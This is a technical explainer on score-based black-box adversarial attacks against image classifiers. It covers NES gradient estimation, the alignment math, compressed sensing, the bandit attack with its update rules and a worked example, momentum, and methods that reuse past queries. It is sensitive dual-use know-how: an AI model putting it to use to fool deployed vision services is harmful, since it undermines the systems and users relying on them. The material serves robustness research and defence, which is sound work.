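# Spatial, low-frequency and temporal priors in score-based black-box attacks

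## Attacking a classifier through its scores, and what a gradient estimate costs

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can give a wrong class the highest score. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can find one with little computation by calculating the gradient, which measures how each pixel value affects the scores, and a few steps along the gradient are often enough. If the attacker can only reach the classifier over a network, they cannot compute the gradient directly. A score-based black-box attack uses only the scores. It submits an image, reads the scores, alters the image and submits it again.

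*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) counts each input sent to the attacked model as one query and treats the number of queries as the main measure of an attack's efficiency. Queries take time and can cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai, whose image-recognition service then charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. An attack of a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

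Some attackers reduce the number of queries by training their own model, called a surrogate, and using its gradients in place of the target's. Others rely on assumptions about the gradient itself: that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values, that gradual changes in brightness across the image matter more than fine detail, or that the gradient changes little from one step of the attack to the next. Such an assumption is called a gradient prior because the attacker makes it before querying. How much a prior helps depends on how many queries the attack needs without it, and that number follows a simple formula.

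### The goal, the bound and the loss

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as follows. A classifier f maps an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, to K scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x). Suppose f classifies x correctly as y. An adversarial example is another image x′, also with values between 0 and 1, that lies within a distance ε of x but scores highest for a class other than y.

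The perturbation bound ε depends on how one measures distance. Under an ℓ∞ bound, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often use ε = 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and Andriushchenko and colleagues set it at 5. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every pixel to the limit, whereas an ℓ2 attacker who changes one region more has less room to change the rest.

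An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular class t, which is harder. For either goal the attacker needs a single number to push upwards, and the usual choice is a margin between two scores:

L(x′) = max{ f_k(x′) : k ≠ y } − f_y(x′)  (untargeted)

L(x′) = f_t(x′) − max{ f_k(x′) : k ≠ t }  (targeted)

The untargeted margin is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Many papers reverse the sign and minimise it, which is the same search. In *Random Logit Scaling*, a study of defences, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) still use these two margins as representative objectives and note that other losses serve the same purpose. One such loss is the standard classification loss, which grows as the classifier loses confidence in the correct class.

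An attacker who can see the scores needs far fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues, in their paper on limited queries, ran targeted attacks with ε = 0.05 on Inception v3, a convolutional network used throughout these experiments. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 when it saw only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million when it saw only the name of the top class. The last figure comes from a smaller test of 100 images and is more than two hundred times the first.

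### What one gradient costs

The attack that most score-based methods imitate needs the gradient ∇L. It is projected gradient ascent, a loop of small steps uphill:

xₜ = Π( xₜ₋₁ + η·sₜ )

Here η is the step size and sₜ is the step direction. Under an ℓ∞ bound, sₜ is the sign of each gradient value, +1 or −1, and under an ℓ2 bound it is the gradient divided by its length. If a step goes past the bound, Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image.

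Without weights, the attacker can still measure a slope. Change one pixel value by a small amount δ, query the classifier, and divide the change in the loss by δ:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + δ·eᵢ) − L(x) ] / δ

where eᵢ stands for a change in coordinate i alone. This is the method of finite differences. It takes one query per coordinate and one more for the unchanged image. Inception v3 reads 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so d = 268,203, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put the price of one gradient at 268,204 queries. At the 2018 Clarifai rate that is roughly $640 for a single step. ZOO, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2017, measures each slope from both sides, at x + δ·eᵢ and x − δ·eᵢ. As Bhambri and colleagues point out, a full gradient then takes two queries per coordinate, and for this reason ZOO updates randomly chosen coordinates and never completes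 the list.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, drop the coordinates altogether. The idea is to replace the loss at x by its average over a cloud of random images around x, each of the form x + σu, where u is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and σ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of that average equals the expected value of L(x + σu)·u/σ. No gradient appears in this expression, only losses, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Ilyas and colleagues, in the paper on limited queries, draw n random directions and query each forwards and backwards:

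ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ]·uᵢ

The pairing reduces the noise in the estimate but requires two queries per direction. For small σ, each bracket is close to 2σ times the slope of the loss along uᵢ, so the estimate is a sum of random directions, each weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it. n can be chosen independently of d, so an attacker can take a step after 50 or 100 queries.

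The quality of the step is another matter. The natural measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient g: 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for one at right angles to g. Take k random directions u₁, …, u_k of length 1 and, to keep the algebra clean, perpendicular to one another. The measured slopes are the inner products ⟨g, uᵢ⟩, and the estimate is ĝ = Σᵢ ⟨g, uᵢ⟩·uᵢ, the projection of g onto the space that the k directions span. For a projection, the squared alignment is the squared length of ĝ divided by that of g:

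cos² = Σᵢ ⟨g, uᵢ⟩² / ‖g‖²

Adding d − k more perpendicular directions to the k queried ones gives a set that spans the whole space, so by Pythagoras the d terms ⟨g, uᵢ⟩²/‖g‖² sum to 1. The directions are random and none is favored, so each term has an expected value of 1/d. The k queried directions therefore give an expected squared alignment of k/d. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) derive the same value in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*. The Gaussian directions of NES are only nearly perpendicular, but the difference is negligible when k is far below d.

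For k = 100 on Inception v3, the formula gives 100/268,203, or 0.00037. The alignment is the square root of this, about 0.019, which corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees. If each direction takes a forward and a backward query, 100 queries cover only 50 directions and the alignment falls to 0.014. Alignment grows only with the square root of k, so reaching 0.1 takes about 2,700 directions and reaching 0.5 takes about 67,000. For small σ, NES is unbiased in the sense that the average of very many estimates would point along g, but a single estimate from 100 directions is about 52 times as long as g, and almost all of that length is noise.

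### Why so poor an estimate still works

*Prior Convictions* tests how much error in the gradient an attack can tolerate. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet images and perturbed each with a single ℓ∞ step of ε = 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. The classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

Half of the signs left to chance come out right, so about 60% of all signs were correct in this test. To first order, a step with these signs raises the loss by a fifth as much as a step with every sign correct. NES with 100 directions gets barely more than half of the signs right, so its step is much worse. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can succeed with a bad gradient, but not that it can succeed in a single step with one as bad as the NES estimate.

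Repeating the estimate over many steps helps because the errors in successive estimates are independent and partly cancel, while the small component along the gradient adds up. If the gradient stayed the same, 100 steps of 100 directions each would add up to a direction with an alignment of about 0.19, the value that k/d gives for 10,000 directions. The gradient changes as the image changes, so this figure is idealised, but it is of the same order as the signal in the one-step test.

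The ℓ∞ bound also helps because it allows a perturbation long enough to move the image some distance along the gradient even when their cosine is small. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. At a cosine of 0.019, only 0.5 of that length lies along the gradient. At 0.19, about 5 does, which is as far as a perfectly aligned ℓ2 attack can move under the bound used by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

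Cheng and colleagues show that, for smooth convex functions, the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to the expected squared alignment. A step estimated from 100 random directions therefore has about 1/2,700 of the guaranteed progress of a step along the true gradient. Doubling the number of directions doubles the progress per step and halves the number of steps, so the total number of queries does not change, and no batch size removes the factor d. A classifier's loss is not convex, and an attacker stops at the first error rather than at the optimum, so real attacks finish far sooner than the theory would require. The proportionality is still the best guide to how much a better estimate helps.

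NES did well for its time. *Prior Convictions* tested it on Inception v3 with untargeted attacks and at most 10,000 queries per image, and reported a mean of 1,735 queries per success under the ℓ∞ bound and 2,938 under the ℓ2 bound. The first figure is less than 1% of the queries needed for one finite-difference gradient. But NES failed on 22.2% of the images under ℓ∞ and 34.4% under ℓ2.

### The best possible estimate, if one knows nothing

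A natural hope is that smarter arithmetic could extract more from the same measurements. Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Prior Convictions* that there is little left to extract. They write the k measured slopes as a system of linear equations, Ag = y, in which each row of the matrix A is a query direction and y lists the slopes. With k equations for d unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit. The classical choice among them is the shortest, the minimum-norm least-squares solution:

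ĝ_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

In the same notation, the NES estimate is Aᵀy. The two estimates differ only by the matrix AAᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between query directions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so when the rows of A have length about 1, AAᵀ is close to the identity and the two estimates are nearly equal.

Their formal theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner products of the two estimates with g differ by at most a constant times √( (k/d)·log³(k/p) )·‖g‖². This bound goes to zero as k/d shrinks, but it is very loose at realistic sizes. For d = 300,000 and k = 100, they compute a bound of 1.25·‖g‖². That is too large to show that the gap is small, because the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g averages about 0.0003·‖g‖² and can never exceed ‖g‖². A simpler argument does show that the gap is small.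 For k = 100 and d = 268,203, standard results on random matrices put the eigenvalues of AAᵀ within about 4% of 1, so the two inner products differ by about 4% at most.

If the measurements contain independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. When k is far below d, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest variance among estimators that reproduce every measurement exactly. Cheng and colleagues derive the same estimator geometrically. Given the slopes along k directions, the vector with the greatest squared alignment with g is the projection of g onto the span of those directions, which is what minimum-norm least squares computes. Any component outside the span would be a guess, as likely to make the estimate worse as better.

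These results treat the gradient g as an arbitrary vector about which the attacker knows nothing beforehand. Ilyas and colleagues observed that real gradients are not arbitrary, and restated the problem as finding the unit vector ĝ that maximises E[ ĝᵀg | I ], where I is whatever the attacker knows before querying. The proof that least squares with random directions is optimal applies only when I is empty.

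Cheng and colleagues' formula for one simple case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the attacker has a candidate direction whose squared alignment with the gradient is D, and queries it along with k random directions perpendicular to it. The expected squared alignment becomes

D + (1 − D)·k/(d − 1)

Suppose the candidate has an alignment of 0.1, so D = 0.01, and the attacker adds 99 random directions. The total is 0.0104, an alignment of 0.10. Random directions alone would have needed about 2,800 measurements to match these 100. If the candidate is worthless, D is near 0 and the attacker has wasted one query. Even a quite bad prior can therefore save queries, provided that the attacker keeps measuring instead of simply trusting it.

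### Why sparsity did not help

Compressed sensing, an established technique in signal processing, recovers a long vector from few measurements. It works when the vector is sparse, meaning that a few of its coordinates carry nearly all of its length, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. Qiu and Tong (2024), in *Gradient Compressed Sensing*, define the condition for gradients: at every point, some s of the d coordinates must hold at least a share ρ of the gradient's squared length (their energy share). The best earlier method for such functions needed on the order of s·log(d/s) queries per step, and theirs needs on the order of s·log log(d/s). If a thousand coordinates dominated an Inception v3 gradient, the older formula would give about 5,600 queries times an unspecified constant, compared with 268,204 for finite differences.

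The saving depends on the gradient being concentrated in a few coordinates. Qiu and Tong split the coordinates at random into groups, so that a group is unlikely to contain more than one large gradient value. In the simplest version of the search within a group, the attacker shifts every coordinate by the same small δ and records the change in the loss, then shifts each coordinate i by δ·i instead and records the change again. If coordinate j has practically all of the gradient in the group, the first change is about δ·gⱼ and the second about δ·j·gⱼ. Dividing the second by the first gives j, so the attacker can find one coordinate among thousands with two measurements and the loss at the unchanged image.

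When several coordinates in the group have gradients of similar size, the quotient mixes their indices and identifies none of them. The full method therefore narrows the group in rounds, using random signs and blocks of coordinates. Even so, its theoretical guarantee requires the large gradient value to be about 135 times the Euclidean length of all the others in the group. In experiments, Qiu and Tong found strong results on test functions of 10,000 dimensions.

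In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether image gradients are sparse. They took 5,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, computed their true gradients through Inception v3, and plotted how much of the gradients' length the largest coefficients accounted for. They tried the raw pixels, wavelets (localised ripples of various sizes, which compress photographs well) and a basis built by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of data. None of the three made the gradients notably sparse. They note that some other basis might, but these were the obvious candidates, and a compressed-sensing attack needs a basis in which the gradient is sparse.

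Sparsity is only one form of prior knowledge. It limits how many coordinates matter but doesn't specify which ones, so the attack uses part of its query budget to find them. A prior that specifies promising directions in advance avoids this search, and it can help even when the gradient is spread over many thousands of coordinates.

### How to read a query count

Papers support claims of query savings with tables of query counts, which are easy to misread. Researchers usually set a limit, most often 10,000 queries per image, and attack only images that the classifier already gets right. The failure rate is the share of those images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the limit. The mean and median query counts cover only the successful attacks.

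Leaving out the failures biases the comparison against the better attack. An invented example has ten images, six easy and four hard, and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy images | 500 queries each | 300 queries each |
| Four hard images | no success | 4,000 queries each |
| Failure rate | 40% | 0% |
| Mean over successes | 500 | 1,780 |
| Median over successes | 500 | 300 |
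| Mean on images that both solve | 500 | 300 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 4,300 | 1,780 |

B needs fewer queries than A on every image that A can solve, and it also solves the four that A cannot. But B's mean over successes is more than three times A's, because it includes those four hard images and A's does not. Lowering the query limit to 1,000 would likewise reduce B's mean from 1,780 to 300, only because its slow successes would become failures.

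Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack, a form of random search, with SimBA-DCT, which tries out cosine waves, under an ℓ2 bound on Inception v3. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries on the images it solved and the Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that every attack in the comparison solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack 352. Averaging over these shared images is the fairest way to compare speed, but it leaves out the hard images, so the result must be reported with the failure rates.

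The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few very slow successes, so the two can differ widely. For one attack with gradient priors on VGG-16-BN, under the ℓ∞ bound, the same authors report a median of 36 queries and a mean of 394. Half of the successful attacks needed at most 36 queries, while a minority of difficult images used most of the total.

Comparisons across papers are the least safe. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with NES on ResNet-50, another standard network, failed on 10.4% of images and took 1,397 queries on average. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues ran NES on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same limit of 10,000 queries and found almost the same mean, 1,406, but failures on only 0.7% of images. Differences in settings can change a result that much even when the attack's name and the architecture are the same.

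The comparison is much cleaner within the 2026 test, because the three relevant attacks each succeeded on more than 99% of the images, so the averages leave out hardly any hard cases. NES took 1,406 queries on average, an attack that adds spatial and temporal priors to gradient estimation took 428, and random search, which estimates no gradient, took 74.

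## Reusing gradient estimates from one step to the next

The NES attack discards its gradient estimate after each step and starts again. This is wasteful if the gradient has hardly changed. The temporal prior is the assumption that the gradient changes little between steps. An attacker who relies on it uses the old estimate as a first guess at the new gradient.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested the assumption that successive gradients are similar. They ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images, computed the true gradient at every step (using the model's weights, which an attacker would not have), and measured the cosine between each gradient and the next. It was typically about 0.9. Successive gradients remained correlated even when the steps were lengthened, up to a Euclidean length of 4.0. That is a typical bound for a whole ℓ2 perturbation, so the old gradient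 keeps some predictive value even after a single step of that size.

The figure of 0.9 is the cosine between two successive true gradients, but the attacker can reuse only their own poor estimate. On Inception v3, an estimate from 100 random directions has an alignment of about 0.019 with the true gradient. If the next gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with that one, the old estimate's alignment with it is about 0.9 × 0.019 = 0.017. This is very low, but it matches the alignment of an estimate from 81 new random directions and requires no further queries.

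### The bandit attack, line by line

Ilyas and colleagues used bandit optimisation to make use of old estimates. In a bandit problem, a player chooses an action each round and learns only the loss of that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is the negative inner product of the guess with the true gradient. The attacker can approximate this loss from scores.

The attacker keeps a latent vector v, with one number per pixel value, and starts it at zero. Each round then has five lines:

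1. Draw a random Gaussian vector u, scaled so that its length is about 1.
2. Query the classifier at two images, x + δ(v + c·u) and x + δ(v − c·u), and call the losses L₊ and L₋. The width c sets how far the two guesses differ, and δ how far each one moves the image.
3. Compute the scaled difference Δ = (L₊ − L₋)/(cδ).
4. Update the latent vector: v ← v + λ·Δ·u, where λ is a learning rate.
5. Move the image: x ← Π(x + η·v/‖v‖) under an ℓ2 bound.

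Δ is positive if the first guess scores higher, which moves v towards u, and negative if the second does, which moves v away from u. When δ is small, the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the v that both guesses contain cancels in the subtraction. Δ is then close to 2⟨g, u⟩, twice the slope along u, and line 4 adds to v an ordinary NES estimate from a single pair of queries. The bandit attack with an additive update is therefore close to NES with one pair per step, except that it keeps a running total instead of starting afresh at each step.

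The 2018 pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order from the update used here but still adds the result to v. Taken literally, this would turn v away from the gradient, so anyone implementing the attack from that pseudocode should check the sign. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write the update with the sign used here. They run the bandit attack, NES and four other score-based attacks on the internal representation of an image generator instead of on pixels, without a surrogate classifier.

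Under an ℓ∞ bound, Ilyas and colleagues keep every entry of v between −1 and 1 and replace line 4 with an exponentiated update. For each entry, set p = (v + 1)/2 and let w be the matching entry of λ·Δ·u. Then

p ← p·eʷ / ( p·eʷ + (1 − p)·e⁻ʷ ),  v ← 2p − 1

This formula is equivalent to adding w to the inverse hyperbolic tangent of v at each update. The latent vector is therefore the same running total as in the additive update, passed through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Line 5 uses only the sign of each entry under this bound, and tanh preserves signs, so the two updates move the image identically for the same measured differences. The squeezing affects only the queries, by limiting how far v can push them from x. Chen and colleagues combine the additive update with sign steps.

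The table below shows one ℓ2 round on an invented four-pixel image, with c = 0.1, δ = 0.1, λ = 0.02 and η = 0.05. The loss at x is −0.400 and rises linearly along the gradient.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| True gradient (unknown to the attacker) | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Latent vector v | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random direction u | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
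| First query | 0.515 | 0.405 | 0.615 | 0.305 |
| Second query | 0.505 | 0.415 | 0.605 | 0.315 |
| New latent vector | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| New image | 0.535 | 0.406 | 0.635 | 0.306 |

The first query returns a loss of −0.315 and the second −0.385. Their difference is 0.070, and dividing by cδ = 0.01 gives Δ = 7. The attacker multiplies u by 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 and adds the result to v, which raises the alignment of v with the gradient from 0.50 to 0.81. A step of length 0.05 along the new v raises the loss to −0.197. The same step would have raised it to −0.275 along the old v and to −0.150 along the true gradient. Pixel 2 still moves the wrong way because one probe was not enough to correct the old value there. The exponentiated update would have given nearly the same vector, with entries of 0.169 and 0.030.

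With four pixels, a single random direction captures a quarter of the gradient's squared length on average. For Inception v3, the average is 1/268,203, so one round barely changes the estimate's alignment with the gradient, and the attack depends on accumulating thousands of rounds.

### A simple model of what memory is worth

A deliberately simplified model shows how the accumulation works. Suppose that each gradient has cosine α with the one before and otherwise turns in a random new direction. The attacker measures k fresh directions per step and combines them with the old estimate as well as possible. Write aₜ for the squared alignment after step t. The old estimate contributes α²·aₜ₋₁, because its alignment shrinks by a factor α when the gradient turns. The fresh directions contribute about k/d, as they do without memory. While the alignment is small,

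aₜ ≈ α²·aₜ₋₁ + k/d

The value stops growing when the loss from turning equals the gain from new queries, which happens at

a = (k/d) / (1 − α²)

For α = 0.9, the squared alignment's limit is 5.3 times k/d, its value without memory. With 100 fresh directions per step on Inception v3, the alignment rises from 0.019 to 0.044, and the squared alignment gets nine-tenths of the way to its limit within 11 steps. The gain depends heavily on α. Memory multiplies the squared alignment by only 1.3 at α = 0.5, by 2 at 0.7, and by 50 at 0.99.

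Large steps and sharp curvature both reduce α, since the gradient can change by at most the curvature times the distance moved. Doubling the step length can therefore reduce α as much as doubling the curvature. The attacker controls the step length but usually doesn't know the curvature.

Noise in the scores also hurts. Line 3 divides the difference between two losses by the small number cδ, which amplifies any rounding or random noise in the scores before it enters v. If the noise in a measured slope is as large as the slope typically is, each query contributes half as much to the squared alignment. Memory still multiplies this smaller contribution by 5.3, but one very inaccurate measurement can stay in v for many steps. A larger δ reduces the noise but makes the slope less accurate, so Ilyas and colleagues treat δ as a setting to tune.

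The model probably underestimates the similarity between gradients at distant steps. It implies a cosine of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 between gradients ten steps apart, and lower values beyond that. But an attacked image stays within the perturbation bound, and the test with steps of length 4.0 suggests that gradients across that whole region are somewhat similar. Old estimates may therefore stay useful for longer than the model predicts.

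It also exaggerates the difference from NES, whose steps already add up in the image. Changes accumulate the same way in random search, since every accepted change stays in the image. An explicit memory improves the direction of the next step, but an attack can get part of the benefit of averaging without one.

### NES against the bandit with memory alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested the temporal prior separately from their spatial one, on 10,000 ImageNet images under the same conditions as their NES attacks on Inception v3. The last row of the table is calculated from the failure rates and the means over successful attacks.

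| | NES, ℓ∞ | Bandit, ℓ∞ | NES, ℓ2 | Bandit, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 22.2% | 11.6% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| Mean queries on images NES solved | 1,735 | 1,214 | 2,938 | 2,421 |
| Mean queries over all successes | 1,735 | 1,781 | 2,938 | 2,690 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 3,570 | 2,734 | 5,367 | 4,912 |

On the images that NES solved, the bandit needed 30% fewer queries than NES under the ℓ∞ bound and 18% fewer under the ℓ2 bound. It also nearly halved the number of failures under ℓ∞. Yet its mean query count over all its successful attacks was slightly higher than NES's under ℓ∞ and only 8% lower under ℓ2.

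The reason is that the bandit's mean includes additional hard images that NES's mean does not. Under ℓ∞, the bandit solved 88.4% of the images and NES solved 77.8%. If the bandit solved every image that NES did, the additional 10.6% must have taken about 5,900 queries each on average to raise the bandit's mean from 1,214 to 1,781. The same calculation for ℓ2 gives about 7,100 queries per image for the extra 4%.

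The savings are real but far below a factor of 5.3, and the experiment does not show that reusing gradient estimates produced all of them, because the two methods also differ in how often they move the image. The bandit moves it after every two queries, whereas NES used 100 queries per step under ℓ∞ and 10 under ℓ2. Within the limit of 10,000 queries, the bandit could take 5,000 steps, while NES could take only 100 under ℓ∞ and 1,000 under ℓ2. Successful ℓ∞ attacks took an average of about 17 steps with NES and almost 900 with the bandit.

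Frequent steps can help even when no gradient estimate is reused. Under ℓ∞, both attacks moved the pixels by 0.01 per step. For a step of fixed length, the gain in the loss is proportional to the alignment, which is proportional to the square root of the number of directions measured. To first order, fifty steps with one pair of queries each therefore gain about seven times as much as one step with fifty pairs.

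This advantage soon disappears, because noise also accumulates over the fifty steps. A pixel that randomly moves up or down by 0.01 at each step is typically 0.05 from its starting value after 25 steps. With ε = 0.05, it has then reached the bound, and the projection cancels much of its later movement. Two-query steps may be practical only with memory, which keeps successive steps pointing in similar directions. Ilyas and colleagues chose the settings of both attacks by grid search, so NES presumably did worse with the other settings they tried.

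The gain was larger under ℓ∞, where the bandit took fifty times as many steps per query as NES, than under ℓ2, where it took five times as many. This fits the idea that step frequency contributed to the gain, although the two settings also differ in other ways. A clean test would run NES with two queries per step, or the bandit with 100.

Ilyas and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that memory improved the estimates. They plotted the correlation between the latent vector and the true gradient over the course of the attacks, and report that their bandit methods beat NES on this measure too. In the simple model, a bandit with one fresh direction per step can match the 50 directions of an NES step only if 1/(1 − α²) is at least 50, which requires α of about 0.99. The gradient must therefore have turned much less between two bandit steps than between two NES steps. One likely reason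 is that v changes little from step to step, so the attack keeps pushing most pixels the same way, and those already at the bound no longer move.

### Checking whether the old direction is still good

The bandit adds new measurements to its running total without testing whether the total still points uphill. In *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019) query the previous step's direction alongside new random ones. If the previous direction is no longer useful, its measured slope is near zero and it contributes almost nothing to the estimate. An attacker can also query several past directions, using one measurement for each.

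The check adds one direction to those the attacker measures at each step. This increases the number of queries by 5% with 20 random directions but doubles it with only one, so Cheng and colleagues advise against very small batches.

Cheng and colleagues' 2021 analysis relates the value of history to the step size. For a smooth convex function, the sharpest curvature determines the step size that guarantees the most progress. They prove that if the attacker uses a fraction s of that step, the old direction keeps at least (1 − s)² of its squared alignment. For s = 0.1 this is 0.81, the same as in the model with α = 0.9. For s = 1 the guarantee is zero. A full step can take the attacker close to the best point along the old direction, where the slope along it vanishes, so that direction may no longer help.

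Taking the guarantee as an equality, memory multiplies the squared alignment by

1 / (1 − (1 − s)²) = 1 / ( s·(2 − s) )

However, for a given alignment, taking a shorter step multiplies the guaranteed progress by s·(2 − s), which exactly cancels the gain in squared alignment from memory. An attacker with memory who takes steps a tenth of the ideal length gets 5.3 times the squared alignment, but the same guaranteed progress per step as an attacker without memory who takes the ideal step. Cheng and colleagues prove a rigorous version of this, up to constant factors, for steps from the ideal length down to about k/d of it.

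On this analysis, memory mainly compensates for steps that are too short, so the factor of 5.3 does not mean that it makes a well-tuned attack five times faster. This is still useful in practice because the attacker doesn't know the curvature, and a step that is safe where the loss curves most sharply is too short elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues built a test function that is much flatter far from its minimum than near it. On that function, the method with history beat the memoryless one even when the memoryless one used the best step size for the function as a whole.

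They then ran targeted attacks on 500 small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, measuring 20 random directions per step. The table gives the median number of queries.

| Step size | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 |
| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 |

Halving the step size roughly doubled the number of queries without history but raised it by only 18% with history. Unlike the 2018 comparison, this one kept the number of random directions per step the same, so step frequency cannot explain the difference. At a step size of 0.2, the longest in the comparison, history reduced the number of queries by 38%, though an attack without history might have reduced that difference by taking still longer steps. Even with history, the number of queries rose as the steps shrank. The theory does not predict this rise, which Cheng and colleagues attribute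 to a loss that is less smooth than the theory requires.

They also tried accelerated random search, which adds a second sequence of points, as accelerated gradient methods do. With history, it needed a median of 484 queries at a step size of 0.2, the same as the simpler method. They suggest that these attacks may finish in too few steps for acceleration to help.

### Momentum and old queries

The most common way of reusing old estimates is momentum, a decaying average of them:

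mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·ĝₜ

The attacker moves the image along mₜ instead of the latest estimate ĝₜ. This requires no extra queries, because the attacker does not measure the old directions again. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists momentum as one of the three most popular methods for optimising from function values alone, along with plain gradient steps and Adam, which also adapts the step size of each coordinate. β determines how quickly old estimates fade. With β = 0.9, an estimate ten steps old has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5%. *AdaMeZO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, relies on this decay. To save memory, it drops estimates beyond a fixed age and regenerates the recent random directions when it needs them.

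The drift model also shows how to choose β. After many steps, momentum multiplies the memoryless squared alignment by

(1 − β²) / (1 − αβ)²

as long as noise makes up almost all of each estimate. The expression is largest at β = α, where it equals 1/(1 − α²), the value for the best possible combination of old and new. An attacker who knew how quickly the gradient turned could thus get the full benefit without querying the old direction again. The next table compares several ways of weighting the past when α = 0.9.

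| Rule for combining estimates | Squared alignment, relative to no memory |
|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 1.0 |
| Equal average of the last 6 | 3.7 |
| Equal average of the last 12 | 4.3 |
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Momentum, β = 0.99 | 1.7 |
| Equal sum of 100 steps | 1.0 |

Keeping old gradient estimates for too long can be as bad as discarding them too soon. After 100 steps, an undecayed sum of the estimates is no better than the latest estimate alone, because it contains the noise of all 100 while most of the old signal comes from outdated gradients. The additive bandit update is such a sum. It still worked on Inception v3, which is further evidence that the gradient turns more slowly between bandit steps than a cosine of 0.9 would imply, or that gradients many steps apart are still similar.

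*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZoAR, which stores the random directions and losses from the last N steps, rather than finished gradient estimates, and computes each new estimate from all of them. ZoAR also subtracts the average of all stored losses from each loss, whereas the usual one-sided estimate subtracts the loss at the current image. This removes the need to query the current image and gives a steadier reference value.

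They prove that the expected estimate is a slightly smoothed average of the gradients at the last N positions, rather than the gradient at the current one. A larger N therefore reduces the random error, whose bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but makes the estimate more out of date. The bound on the error from outdated gradients grows with the square of the step size, so an attacker taking longer steps should use fewer past positions.

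Qiu and colleagues tested ZoAR in attacks on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and counted the steps until the first success, averaged over five runs. They combined it with two rules for turning estimates into steps, both of which already use momentum. With the rule from *ZO-AdaMM* (2019), an adaptive momentum method, the attack took about 6,530 steps without ZoAR, 3,260 with only the averaged reference value, and 1,100 when it also reused old queries. With R-AdaZO, a newer rule that suppresses more noise on its own, the three figures were 2,330, 1,240 and 856.

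These results separate the effect of history from the effect of the better reference value. Reusing old queries cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.0 with the first rule and 1.4 with the second. The gain was smaller where the update rule had already averaged out more of the noise. ZoHS, a comparison method that reuses past gradient estimates, showed a similar pattern. It needed about 3,690 steps with the ZO-AdaMM rule but saved no steps with R-AdaZO. Several kinds of memory in one attack have partly overlapping effects, so their savings do not simply multiply.

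Other methods use stored queries more elaborately. *Zeroth-Order Optimization with Trajectory-Informed Derivative Estimation* (2023) estimates derivatives from a model of the loss fitted only to queries already made along the search path, so the attacker needs no second classifier. *ReLIZO* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear function through new and old queries together. In the MNIST test by Qiu and colleagues, it did not produce a successful attack within the query budget. *Accelerating Model-Free Optimization via Averaging of Cost Samples* (2025) averages stored directions, weighted by stored measurements. It proves fast convergence to the neighbourhood of the optimum for strongly convex functions, but its simulations are regression problems, whose losses are much better behaved than a classifier's.

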